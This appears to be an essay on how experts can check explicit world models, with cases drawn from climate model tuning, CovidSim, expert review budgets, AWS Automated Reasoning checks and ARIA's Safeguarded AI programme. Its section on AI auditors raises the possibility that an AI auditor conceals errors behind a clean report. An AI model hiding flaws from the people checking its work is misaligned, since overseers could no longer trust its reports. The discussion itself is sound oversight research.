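A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. The equations come from well-established physics, such as the Navier-Stokes equations for moving fluids. Lenhard notes in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016) that climate scientists call this part the "dynamical core" and more or less agree about it.

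Many clouds are much smaller than the grid boxes, so the core can't calculate them. Modelers instead write a parameterization, a sub-model that estimates the combined effect of small processes on a whole box. A cloud parameterization typically contains more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most of them without a clear physical meaning. One number might control how readily air takes up moisture, replacing a calculation that would have to follow individual molecules. Modelers can't look up the right value for a number like this, so they tune it, which means choosing a value by running the model and comparing the result with observations, such as the average cloud cover over the tropics.

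The code of a climate model can also run to several million lines (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*). Reading one million lines at ten lines a minute would take about a working year. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), the code represents knowledge from dozens of scientific subfields, and no one scientist fully understands it. So premise 1, that experts can understand the parts, holds for climate models only if we count many experts together.

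### Lenhard and Winsberg's argument

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to trace a climate model's successes and failures to its parts. O’Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, a reply from 2023, finds three premises about the models in their argument:

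1. Modules interact during the run. The cloud module changes the heat and moisture that the other modules receive, and they in turn change the clouds at the next step. The simulated climate is therefore not a sum of results that each module produced separately. Lenhard and Winsberg's term "fuzzy modularity" covers this interaction as well as the blurred boundaries between modules.
2. Developers fit fixes to the existing whole. A "kludge" is a clumsy repair that works for reasons nobody fully understands. It improves the model as it is at the time, but may do harm after other parts change.
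3. Old choices become hard to remove. Once later modules depend on a kludge, taking it out can break them. The philosopher William Wimsatt's name for this is "generative entrenchment".

Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that climate models face a form of confirmation holism: evidence counts for or against a model only as a whole. If a simulation gets rainfall wrong, something in the model is wrong, but the result doesn't show which part. This is a separate problem from the one established by the composability theorems, that a model can be invalid even when all its parts are valid. Lenhard and Winsberg also expect different models to keep making different forecasts.

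They support the argument with the history of projects that compare models. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their models under the same conditions. The organizers hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components. But according to a review in the late 1990s, some errors remained unexplained, and later projects postponed this goal or largely dropped it.

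### How tuning hides errors

Lenhard later extended the argument from climate models to simulation in general, with tuning as a main reason. For example, the hospital might simulate its robot's trips with two modules, one for corridors and one for lifts. The corridor module makes each trip 20 seconds too long, and someone has tuned the lift module to be 20 seconds too short so that the total matches the recorded times. Because the total is right, the simulator passes the hospital's behavioral check. If an engineer then replaces the corridor module with an accurate one, every prediction becomes 20 seconds too short. She may well blame the new module, although the error is in the lift module.

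Something similar can happen whenever developers tune parts of a model according to how the whole model behaves, because every model has gaps and bugs, and tuning makes them compensate for each other. Lenhard notes that a new cloud parameterization with a better theoretical basis takes years to develop and then has to compete with a well-tuned older one. He also describes chemical engineers who built a simulation around commercial software whose code they couldn't see and their field generally considered poor. They modified their own code until the whole simulation behaved as expected in known cases. An expert who read those modifications would find no theoretical reason for them.

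This makes structural checks harder. A fire officer can tell that rule 1 of the robot's model is false without running it, but a cloud expert can't tell whether a tuned number is right without knowing what the rest of the model does. Lenhard infers that developers can't fully verify such a model before they validate it, and that tests of its overall performance become the main evidence. He accepts that holism is a matter of degree. Disciplined programmers could in principle keep their modules separate, but he thinks deadlines and borrowed code usually prevent it.

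### O'Loughlin's reply

O'Loughlin answers that climate scientists do trace errors to parts of their models, and he makes three objections to the skeptical argument. One is that the argument is inconsistent, because Lenhard and Winsberg themselves grant that scientists tracked down some errors in the comparison projects.

He also finds their standard unclear. They require scientists to identify "the extent to which" each sub-model contributes to a success or failure. If a team shows that the cloud module caused an error, a skeptic can always ask whether it was 100% to blame or only 50%. On that reading, no evidence could count as a diagnosis, and there would have been no reason to consult the history of AMIP.

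His remaining objection is that the premises describe a single model, but the failures occurred when people compared dozens. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed a "first law of climate modeling", to make no more than one change at a time. The AMIP models differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of how each had been tuned mostly stayed with the group that built it. So the comparisons could have failed even if every group had understood its own model perfectly.

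AMIP also produced more diagnoses than the skeptical account suggests. It led to 26 diagnostic subprojects, several of which identified sources of error. In one, Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry in 15 of the models. In some models, the heat flowed north across much of the southern hemisphere, the wrong direction. The researchers suspected clouds, because earlier comparisons had shown that the effect of clouds on radiation differed between models. When they repeated the calculation with observed values for the effect of clouds in place of the simulated ones, the heat flowed in the right direction.

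Knowing a model's parts can also lead researchers to blame the wrong one for an error. Another subproject examined four models descended from the same code, three of which used the same parameterization for convective clouds, the kind that form in rising air. Those three did not make similar errors despite sharing it. Differences in how the models handled land and radiation seemed to matter more.

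Comparing models can also expose an omission. In a later project on spraying sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, one of four models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of the resulting particles, which the other three included. The researchers used this omission to explain why the model's ozone results differed from the others'.

O'Loughlin suggests that modelers build an "error repertoire", a record of past errors, their causes, and how people found them. He also wants modelers to write down which errors they expect before they look at the output, since it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards. He would start with three or four models, because diagnosis seems to work best when each model's developers can take part.

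### Nearly 300 runs of one model

O'Loughlin's main example of diagnosing an error within a single model comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). As he tells it, scientists ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why its surface temperatures were too high, and traced the problem to its cloud components.

*Credibility via Coupling* (Mayernik, 2021), the original account, describes a more complicated process. The team did the nearly 300 runs while developing a new version of the model, and many of them produced temperature trends that did not match the warming observed in the twentieth century. The team found that the trend depended on which of two datasets the model used for emissions of aerosols, small particles in the air that affect how clouds form. One dataset came from the latest international comparison project and the other from the project before it.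 Further runs showed that the model's cloud components were the main reason the two datasets gave different results.

After 300 runs, the team had found the component that responded to the emissions, but still didn't know whether the fault was in the model, the data or both. One configuration came close to the observed warming with the older emissions data but not with the newer data. The newer dataset had already needed several corrections, including one for errors that users had discovered.

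The scientists knew from physics that aerosols affect clouds, which told them where to look. They could not have learned how much the effect mattered in their model just by reading it, so they needed repeated runs. The model's explicit structure still helped, because they could change the cloud component while leaving the rest alone. Researchers can also run a neural network 300 times with different inputs, but it may have no separate cloud component to change.

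In *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker), Lenhard says that modelers gain a "pragmatic" understanding from working with their models. They develop a feel for which adjustments produce which behavior, as a technician does with a machine. This is a problem for plans that rely on outside auditors. A cloud physicist who had never run the NCAR model could read its cloud code, but she would lack much of the knowledge that its developers used.

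### A better cloud model with worse results

The finished NCAR model, CESM2, had a more serious problem. Its equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, was above 5°C, while earlier versions had given between 2°C and 4°C. Yet CESM2 reproduced twentieth-century warming well and matched many present-day observations better than its predecessor.

The conference paper *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) asks how more realistic models can get worse results. One possible answer is compensating errors, as in the two-module simulation of the robot's trips. If CESM2 exaggerated both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols, the two errors could have largely canceled out over the twentieth century, when both kinds of emissions were rising.

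Researchers needed a climate in which the errors would not cancel. E&E News reports that Jiang Zhu, Christopher Poulsen and Bette Otto-Bliesner used CESM2 to simulate the Early Eocene, a very warm period about 50 million years ago, and got temperatures that were far too high. When Zhu and others simulated the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the temperatures were far too low.

They then looked for the cause in *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, mainly by replacing one new cloud scheme at a time with its older version. Geological evidence suggests that the ice age was about 5.6°C colder than the preindustrial climate, with a plausible range of 4.4°C to 6.8°C. These runs used a coarser grid to save computing time, which is partly why the first sensitivity in the table is higher than the usual figure for CESM2:

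| Version of the model | Ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| All new cloud schemes | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| All old cloud schemes | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |
| Old ice-formation scheme, rest new | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| Old microphysics scheme (droplets and ice crystals), rest new | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Old turbulence scheme, rest new | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |

The swaps showed that the new ice-formation scheme and the new microphysics contributed to the higher sensitivity and the new turbulence scheme did not, but they don't show how much of the increase is due to each. Going from all old schemes to all new ones raises the sensitivity by 2.4°C. Restoring the old ice-formation scheme removes 2.3°C of that, and restoring the old microphysics removes 1.8°C, which together exceed the whole increase. This can happen when an effect requires both parts. Similarly,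 deleting either rule 5 or rule 6 of the robot's model ends the conflict over the lift, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the conflict is due to rule 5. Lenhard and Winsberg were right that scientists may be unable to say how much each part contributes, but the scientists could still find things to fix.

One of these was a limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud, which earlier developers had introduced to stop an older scheme from creating too much ice. The program calculated the limit by adding up the sources of ice. When developers installed the new ice-formation scheme, they left its source out of the sum, so the scheme could add to the mass of ice but not to the number of particles. The limit had outlived its purpose, much as the premises about kludges and entrenchment would predict. The omission was also a specific mistake in a specific part of the code, which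 supports O'Loughlin. To find it by reading the code, someone would have had to notice that the limit no longer matched the scheme.

Removing the limit reduced the ice-age cooling to about 7°C but revealed another problem. In parts of the northern hemisphere, the simulated clouds now had roughly ten times as many ice particles as real ones. Running the microphysics in steps of 75 seconds instead of ten minutes lowered the number of particles and further reduced the model's sensitivity. With both changes and a little more tuning, the sensitivity was about 4°C, and the model still reproduced the warming of the twentieth century.

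The repaired model remained slightly too cold in a longer simulation of the ice age. The researchers had used ice-age temperatures to choose their changes, so a good match to those temperatures is now weaker evidence for the model. A different period, such as the Eocene, would be a more independent test.

### CovidSim: faults in the code

Scientists have compared climate models with observations for decades, but the epidemic simulator CovidSim influenced a national decision within weeks. Imperial College London adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza, and it represents individual people who can infect each other at home, at school and at work. In March 2020 its predictions, published as Report 9, helped move the UK government towards suppressing the virus.

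Outsiders could not inspect the code at first. Imperial released a reworked version that spring, and programmers soon criticized its quality. Some complained that runs with the same inputs and the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices) could give different results. An experienced programmer can recognize this failure of verification without knowing any epidemiology.

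The criticism didn't show that the published predictions were wrong, though. Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, reran the simulations in 2020 and got numbers mostly within 5% of those in Report 9. Another team, with members in Amsterdam, London and Poznań, later reproduced the results exactly with the original code, but only in one cloud computing environment. Their attempts on a Linux machine failed. Reproducing the results shows that the program produced the reported numbers, but it doesn't test the program's assumptions about the virus.

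### CovidSim: uncertain inputs

The second team then measured how much those assumptions mattered. CovidSim had 940 input parameters, many of which had no role in simulating COVID-19, such as those for vaccination. With advice from Imperial's developers, the team explored 60 parameters and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each one a plausible range based on data or expert opinion, then ran the program with different combinations of values, about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

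In both scenarios, school closures and social distancing begin when weekly admissions to intensive care pass one threshold and end when they fall below another. The table gives the spread of the inputs and outputs as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People each case infects without any measures | 2.4 | 2.6 |
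| Weekly admissions that start and end the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification (output spread divided by input spread) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of the variance due to three inputs | about 50% | about 67% |

The three inputs were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. Small errors in such inputs matter because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, a week's delay leads to about five times as many infections.

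For the stricter scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths. The average across the team's runs was almost twice that, and a few combinations of plausible inputs gave five or six times as many. Even these wide ranges did not match the UK's actual deaths. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both scenarios, and the results depended heavily on the chosen thresholds and infection rate. Report 9's main message was that the country would need several measures at once, and it had not claimed that its settings would match the coming months.

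An epidemiologist can understand what the delay before isolation is, but in March 2020 nobody knew how long it would be. Fixing every bug in CovidSim would not have reduced that uncertainty. The sensitivity analysis used the program as it was, so it could not reveal a coding mistake that affected every run or a process that the model left out.

Sensitivity analysis can still make expert reading far more efficient. An expert with a week to review 940 parameters would do well to spend most of it on these three. However, the team varied only parameters that it or Imperial's developers had selected, so if they wrongly dismissed an important one, the analysis would not have revealed the mistake.

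### What credibility standards require

Under formal simulation standards, expert review is only part of the evidence. NASA's standard for models and simulations calls for separate assessments of verification, validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, and how much the results change when the inputs do. For medical devices, the ASME V&V 40 standard and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration base the amount of evidence needed on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how much the decision depends on the model.

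Climate science relies more on shared tests. In *Systematic benchmarking of climate models*, Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) say that a meaningful evaluation needs reference observations, uncertainty estimates and carefully chosen metrics. The choice of metrics matters for a model like CESM2, which did well on twentieth-century warming and badly on the ice age.

A hospital that followed the approach for medical devices would require different evidence for different uses of the same robot model. It might accept a fire officer's reading of the model and a few weeks of logged trips if the model only scheduled deliveries. If the hospital also used the model to show that robots would never block an escape route, it would need much stronger evidence, including tests of the lift and doors under alarm conditions.

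## What expert checking costs and who bears it

Testing an opaque system is mostly work for machine-learning staff, but much of the work of checking an explicit world model falls to domain experts, who are scarce and may have to learn a formal language before they can start. This is probably the most practical objection to explicit world models. A hospital, for example, can hire testers to follow a robot and record what it does, but the people who could check a model of its fire doors, lifts and wards are its own fire officer, lift engineer and nurses, who already have other work.

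Builders of expert systems had the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs, such as XCON, reasoned from rules that a "knowledge engineer" obtained by interviewing specialists. The interviews were so slow that researchers named the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The planners of Cyc, a project to write down common sense, expected 350 person-years and 250,000 rules to be enough, according to the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2024). By 2017 the project had taken about 1,000 person-years and $120 million, and Cyc contained 21 million axioms and rules.

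### What one statement costs

By those figures, Cyc cost about $5.70 per statement. In *How much is a triple?*, Paulheim (2018) estimated that statements cost $2 to $6 each in knowledge bases that people wrote by hand, and 1 to 15 cents each in those that programs built.

These are the costs of creating statements, and checking them costs extra. *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement* (Mortensen, Telis and colleagues, 2016) compared a crowd with medical experts at checking relations in SNOMED CT. The experts cost $2.00 per relation and the crowd cost $0.50, or two cents for each of 25 online workers. The studies differ in date and task, so the comparison is rough, but an expert's check seems to cost about as much as writing a simple statement by hand, and 13 to 200 times as much as producing one automatically. When a machine writes the model, checking may therefore account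 for nearly all of the cost.

The crowd costs less than experts, but that only helps where the crowd knows the subject. It did about as well as individual experts on SNOMED CT but poorly on the Gene Ontology. Mortensen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the web has much less material about the Gene Ontology's concepts, and they suggest using the number of search results to decide which relations to send to a crowd. Nurses themselves would have to check a rule about how they use one particular corridor, since the web is unlikely to cover it.

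More difficult statements take far longer. Browning and colleagues needed ten months to write and review 50 theorem statements in Lean, although that included adding missing definitions to the shared library. The Lean specialists also needed twelve of the original authors to answer questions about their work, partly because papers leave conventions unstated. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean several different things, and papers don't always specify which. Another 157 papers from the same period remain, and most of their theorems are harder to state.

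### A budget for 10,000 rules

Suppose a hospital has a model with 10,000 rules, and two experts each read all of them at five minutes a rule. They earn $100 an hour and each need a week to learn the notation. They disagree about one rule in ten and discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes.

| Task | Expert-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the notation | 80 | $8,000 |
| First reading | 1,667 | $166,700 |
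| Settling disagreements | 500 | $50,000 |
| **Total for the first review** | **2,247** | **$224,700** |
| Yearly re-review if 10% of rules change | 167 | $16,700 |
| The same, plus five connected rules for each changed rule | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly re-review if 50% of rules change, as in XCON | 833 | $83,300 |

The connected rules matter because a new rule can conflict with an unchanged one. The last row excludes them, and when half the rules change every year, the experts might as well reread the whole model.

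A large hospital could probably find $225,000, but finding the experts' hours is harder. If each expert can spare half a day a week, the first reading takes four years. If 10% of the rules change at random each year, about a third will have changed at least once by then.

The total depends heavily on the five-minute figure. *Crowdsourcing and curation* reports that trained curators took about 5.5 minutes to extract the relations between drugs and diseases from one abstract in a highly optimized workflow, and that 15 to 20 minutes is more typical. At 15 to 20 minutes, the first reading would take 5,000 to 6,700 hours. At the speed of the clinicians who rated rules about ventilated children, it would take less than 170 hours, but their task was easier.

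The budget also covers only reading the rules one at a time. Ten thousand rules form about 50 million pairs, too many for anyone to read, and the experts would need separate time to think about what the model leaves out.

Reading a random sample takes much less time than reading every rule. Having both experts read 300 rules takes 50 hours of work. If they find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule bounds the share of rules with errors they would notice at about 1%. That might be enough to decide whether to review the whole model. It wouldn't be enough for a safety proof, which may depend on one of the 9,700 rules they didn't read.

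### What a fair comparison would count

None of these figures is paired with a comparable one for an opaque system. Testing such a system also takes expert time, because someone who knows about fires has to devise the alarm scenarios and judge whether the robot behaved acceptably. Any comparison should also count simulators, supervised trials, and any harm the trials cause.

Retesting also takes time. To show that the robot fails on at most one trip in 1,000, the hospital needs 3,000 trips without a failure. If an attendant spends ten minutes on each trip, that is 500 hours. Retraining a neural network can change its behavior in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining, so a cautious hospital would repeat the trips for each new version. Testing five versions would take 2,500 hours, more than the experts spent on their first review.

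However, attendants cost less per hour than fire officers and are easier to hire. The budget leaves out some costs of the explicit model, such as writing the rules, comparing their predictions with real events, and testing the cameras and motors that the rules don't describe. The money also buys different evidence in each case, since the trips give a numerical bound for ordinary conditions, while nobody knows what share of the errors the two readers would find.

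A fair comparison would also count the work of repairing mistakes. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models build interactive tools for business questions, such as what happens to profit if marketing spending rises. When the models wrote the tool's code directly, it often looked plausible but dropped a constraint, and someone had to read the code line by line to notice. When the models first wrote an explicit specification, each mistake was in a named part of it, such as the objective. Targeted repairs then raised the share of correct specifications from 52% to 80%. The comparison should also include the labor of the people who wrote down the intended analysis for all 405 questions beforehand.

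### Judging examples instead of formulas

An expert who can't read a formula may still recognize bad behavior when she sees it. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this to find a temporal logic formula without showing it to the expert:

1. The expert labels a few example runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. A program lists every formula, up to a certain size, that fits her labels.
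3. It picks two of these formulas and constructs a run that one allows and the other forbids.
4. She labels that run, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with her.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't tell the remaining formulas apart.

In one example, a robot must deliver each item before it picks up the next. At one point, the program's best candidate rule requires only that some delivery follow every pickup. The program therefore shows the user a run with two pickups and then one delivery, to accept or reject. The user rejects the run, which rules out the candidate rule.

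The method identified all 36 target formulas in the experiments when the program compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when runs could contain any sequence of events, and 2.5 when runs had to be possible in a particular environment.

The expert in these experiments was a program that always gave the right label. A human expert will sometimes give a wrong one, and in step 4 a wrong label deletes the correct formula. The method is also limited to a fixed list of events. If the list contains pickups and deliveries but no people, the expert will never be asked to label a run in which the robot hits someone. The method may not save much time, since labeling 16 examples at 20 seconds each takes more than the five minutes allowed for reading a rule. Its main benefits are that experts don't have to learn the notation and that it avoids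 the misreadings even trained people make.

There is some evidence that well-chosen examples help people. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a tool that shows programmers test cases on which several AI-written candidate programs disagree. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", a programmer might have to decide whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the programmer answers no, TiCoder drops the candidates that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The gain was much larger than in the capture-the-flag experiment, where drawing example runs barely helped. One difference is that TiCoder finds the revealing example, which participants in that experiment had to think of themselves. But the TiCoder study was small, and its participants were programmers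 working on benchmark problems.

### Cross-checking in two languages

Software can also remove some bad specifications before an expert sees them. One method is to have a language model write the same specification many times and keep the most common version, but the model may repeat the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 attempts at a specification, five were correct, but eight shared an error that always allowed the answer −1, so the most common version was wrong.

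Dai and colleagues instead build two small formal languages for each task. Both can express the intended specification, but their building blocks differ too much for the model to copy the structure of one version into the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. This raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12% on one set of programming tasks and 43% on a harder set, compared with the best alternative they tested.

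Agreement between the versions can't show that the request was right. If the hospital asks for a lift "within two minutes" but means two minutes from the call to the robot's arrival upstairs, both versions may faithfully express the wrong requirement. Dai and colleagues accept that software can't check a formula against the user's intent, because only the user knows it. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

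A user who knows exactly what she wants may still not be good at reading formulas. In Lahiri's example, expert reviewers rated a specification for the shared-elements task "strong". It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Automated tests showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. Anyone shown the empty list can see that this is wrong, so it is useful to have software find the case and a person judge it.

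Someone also has to check a world model against measurements that users cannot supply. The hospital can decide how long it is willing to wait for a lift, but someone has to time the lift to learn how long it takes.

### Screening for likely errors

Programs can also reduce how much an expert has to read. The method in *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* searched 358,356 SNOMED CT concepts and found 982 suspected omissions. At five minutes each, one expert could review these in about 82 hours, while reading every concept at that rate would take nearly 30,000 hours. This reduction applies only to the kind of omission the method can detect.

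Language models can look for a wider range of errors, but they raise more false alarms. When GPT-5.2 audited formal mathematics problems, only 24% of its reports were correct. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each report, she spends about 42 minutes for every real error she finds. That time is easier to justify for a rule that would leave a robot in front of a fire door than for a typing mistake.

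### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product, Automated Reasoning checks, that gives domain experts much of this work. It compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. A policy is a set of explicit rules that a business relies on and that people who don't work in software have to check, though it isn't a world model. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect, test and correct. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the conversation into the same logical terms, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

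*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) tested the effect of expert vetting, using Ryanair's refund policy. Before vetting, the system wrongly approved 2 of 62 test answers and recognized 11 of the 44 correct ones. After "several person-hours" of vetting, it wrongly approved none and recognized 20. About two thirds of the tests were available during the vetting, so results might be worse on entirely new questions.

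Some of that work was beyond any translator. The policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who fly anyway can claim it, so the airline has to decide. In another case, a test question exposed a conflict between a rule that denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated and a rule that granted them to passengers the airline had refused to board.

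Larger policies take much more work to check. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. If two experts each spent five minutes on every rule, they would need about 245 hours in total, and the variables' descriptions also need checking. An and colleagues call vetting "a significant upfront cost", though a company can reuse the vetted rules for every later answer.

AWS says it designed the feature so that staff such as HR personnel can encode what they know "without technical intermediaries", but its guidance suggests that they still have a fair amount to learn. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns against writing "eligible for parental leave" as a rule by itself, because the solver will take it to mean that everyone is always eligible. It also recommends describing each variable in detail. If a variable counts months of service and its description doesn't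 say so, the system may record an employee's two years as 2 instead of 24. AWS advises starting with one section of a document, and considers ten well-tested rules more useful than a hundred untested ones.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* reports that customers found the repeated testing and correcting the hardest part. Experts used to go through several rounds of editing formal logic by hand. A newer tool proposes changes to the rules, runs the saved tests on them, and shows the expert the results. The rules don't change until she approves. The post tells users they can accept a proposal "with confidence" if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. That seems too confident, since the tool adjusted the rules to pass those tests. Withholding some tests from the tool would give the expert better evidence.

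Omissions remain a problem. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The system might approve the statement if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

The experts' early work can save them time later. AWS describes a customer whose experts had spent about eight hours checking each installation proposal by hand. If vetting a set of rules took 200 hours and cut each check to four hours, the experts would recover the time they spent vetting after 50 proposals.

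### Does an AI auditor bring the opacity back?

If there aren't enough experts, the hospital could have an AI system audit most of the rules. A critic can object that this defeats the purpose, because the hospital chose a readable model to avoid trusting an opaque system and would now have to trust one to check the model.

The best reply is that people can check a counterexample without trusting the auditor that produced it. Suppose an AI system reports that the robot's rules fail if the alarm sounds while the robot is in the lift. The fire officer can confirm this by applying rules 5 and 6 to that one case, without knowing how the AI system found it or whether the system understands lifts.

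This reply doesn't cover an audit that finds nothing. A clean report could mean that the rules are sound or that the auditor missed or even concealed something, and the report gives the fire officer nothing to check. She could plant errors and see how many the auditor catches, though that tests the auditor only on the kinds of error she thought to plant. She could also use several auditors. Browning and colleagues ran models from two companies, which helps if the models miss different errors, but Dai and colleagues cite evidence that even different models tend to make the same mistakes.

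For some properties, an AI system can support a report of no problems with a proof. If it claims that the rules never allow the robot to block an escape route, a small trusted program can check the proof without relying on the system that found it. Humans then have to check only the rules and the definition of "block". The project behind *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) divided its work this way, keeping the final theorem statements separate from the supporting proofs so that a reviewer could judge what Lean had to prove without retracing the AI agents' work. Humans have more to check for a hospital, because the rules also have to describe the building accurately.

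### ARIA's change of course

The British research agency ARIA has reorganized its Safeguarded AI programme around a similar division of labor. It had planned a competition to fund a team that would develop specialized AI to use the programme's modeling and proof tools, but canceled it shortly before applications closed. In November 2025 David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway.

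Ammann, the new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI to building the tools. AI agents are to do the hard work of searching for proofs, and a small trusted checker is to verify the proofs they find. Humans are to audit the specifications and assumptions, using software that shows them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann hopes a small team could then reliably oversee a much larger fleet of AI agents.

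The plan accounts for the shortage of experts and assigns them the work that a proof checker can't do. But the auditing software is still a research goal, and the thesis sets no target detection rate for the people who will use it. The programme's first focus is cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall. That is probably an easier place to start than a hospital, because much of a firewall's environment is documented software and protocols.

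Ammann also wants the people a system affects to help decide which risks are acceptable. In a hospital, they would include patients and night staff. These people could say how long a robot may block a corridor, but they have even less time than the fire officer to read 10,000 rules.
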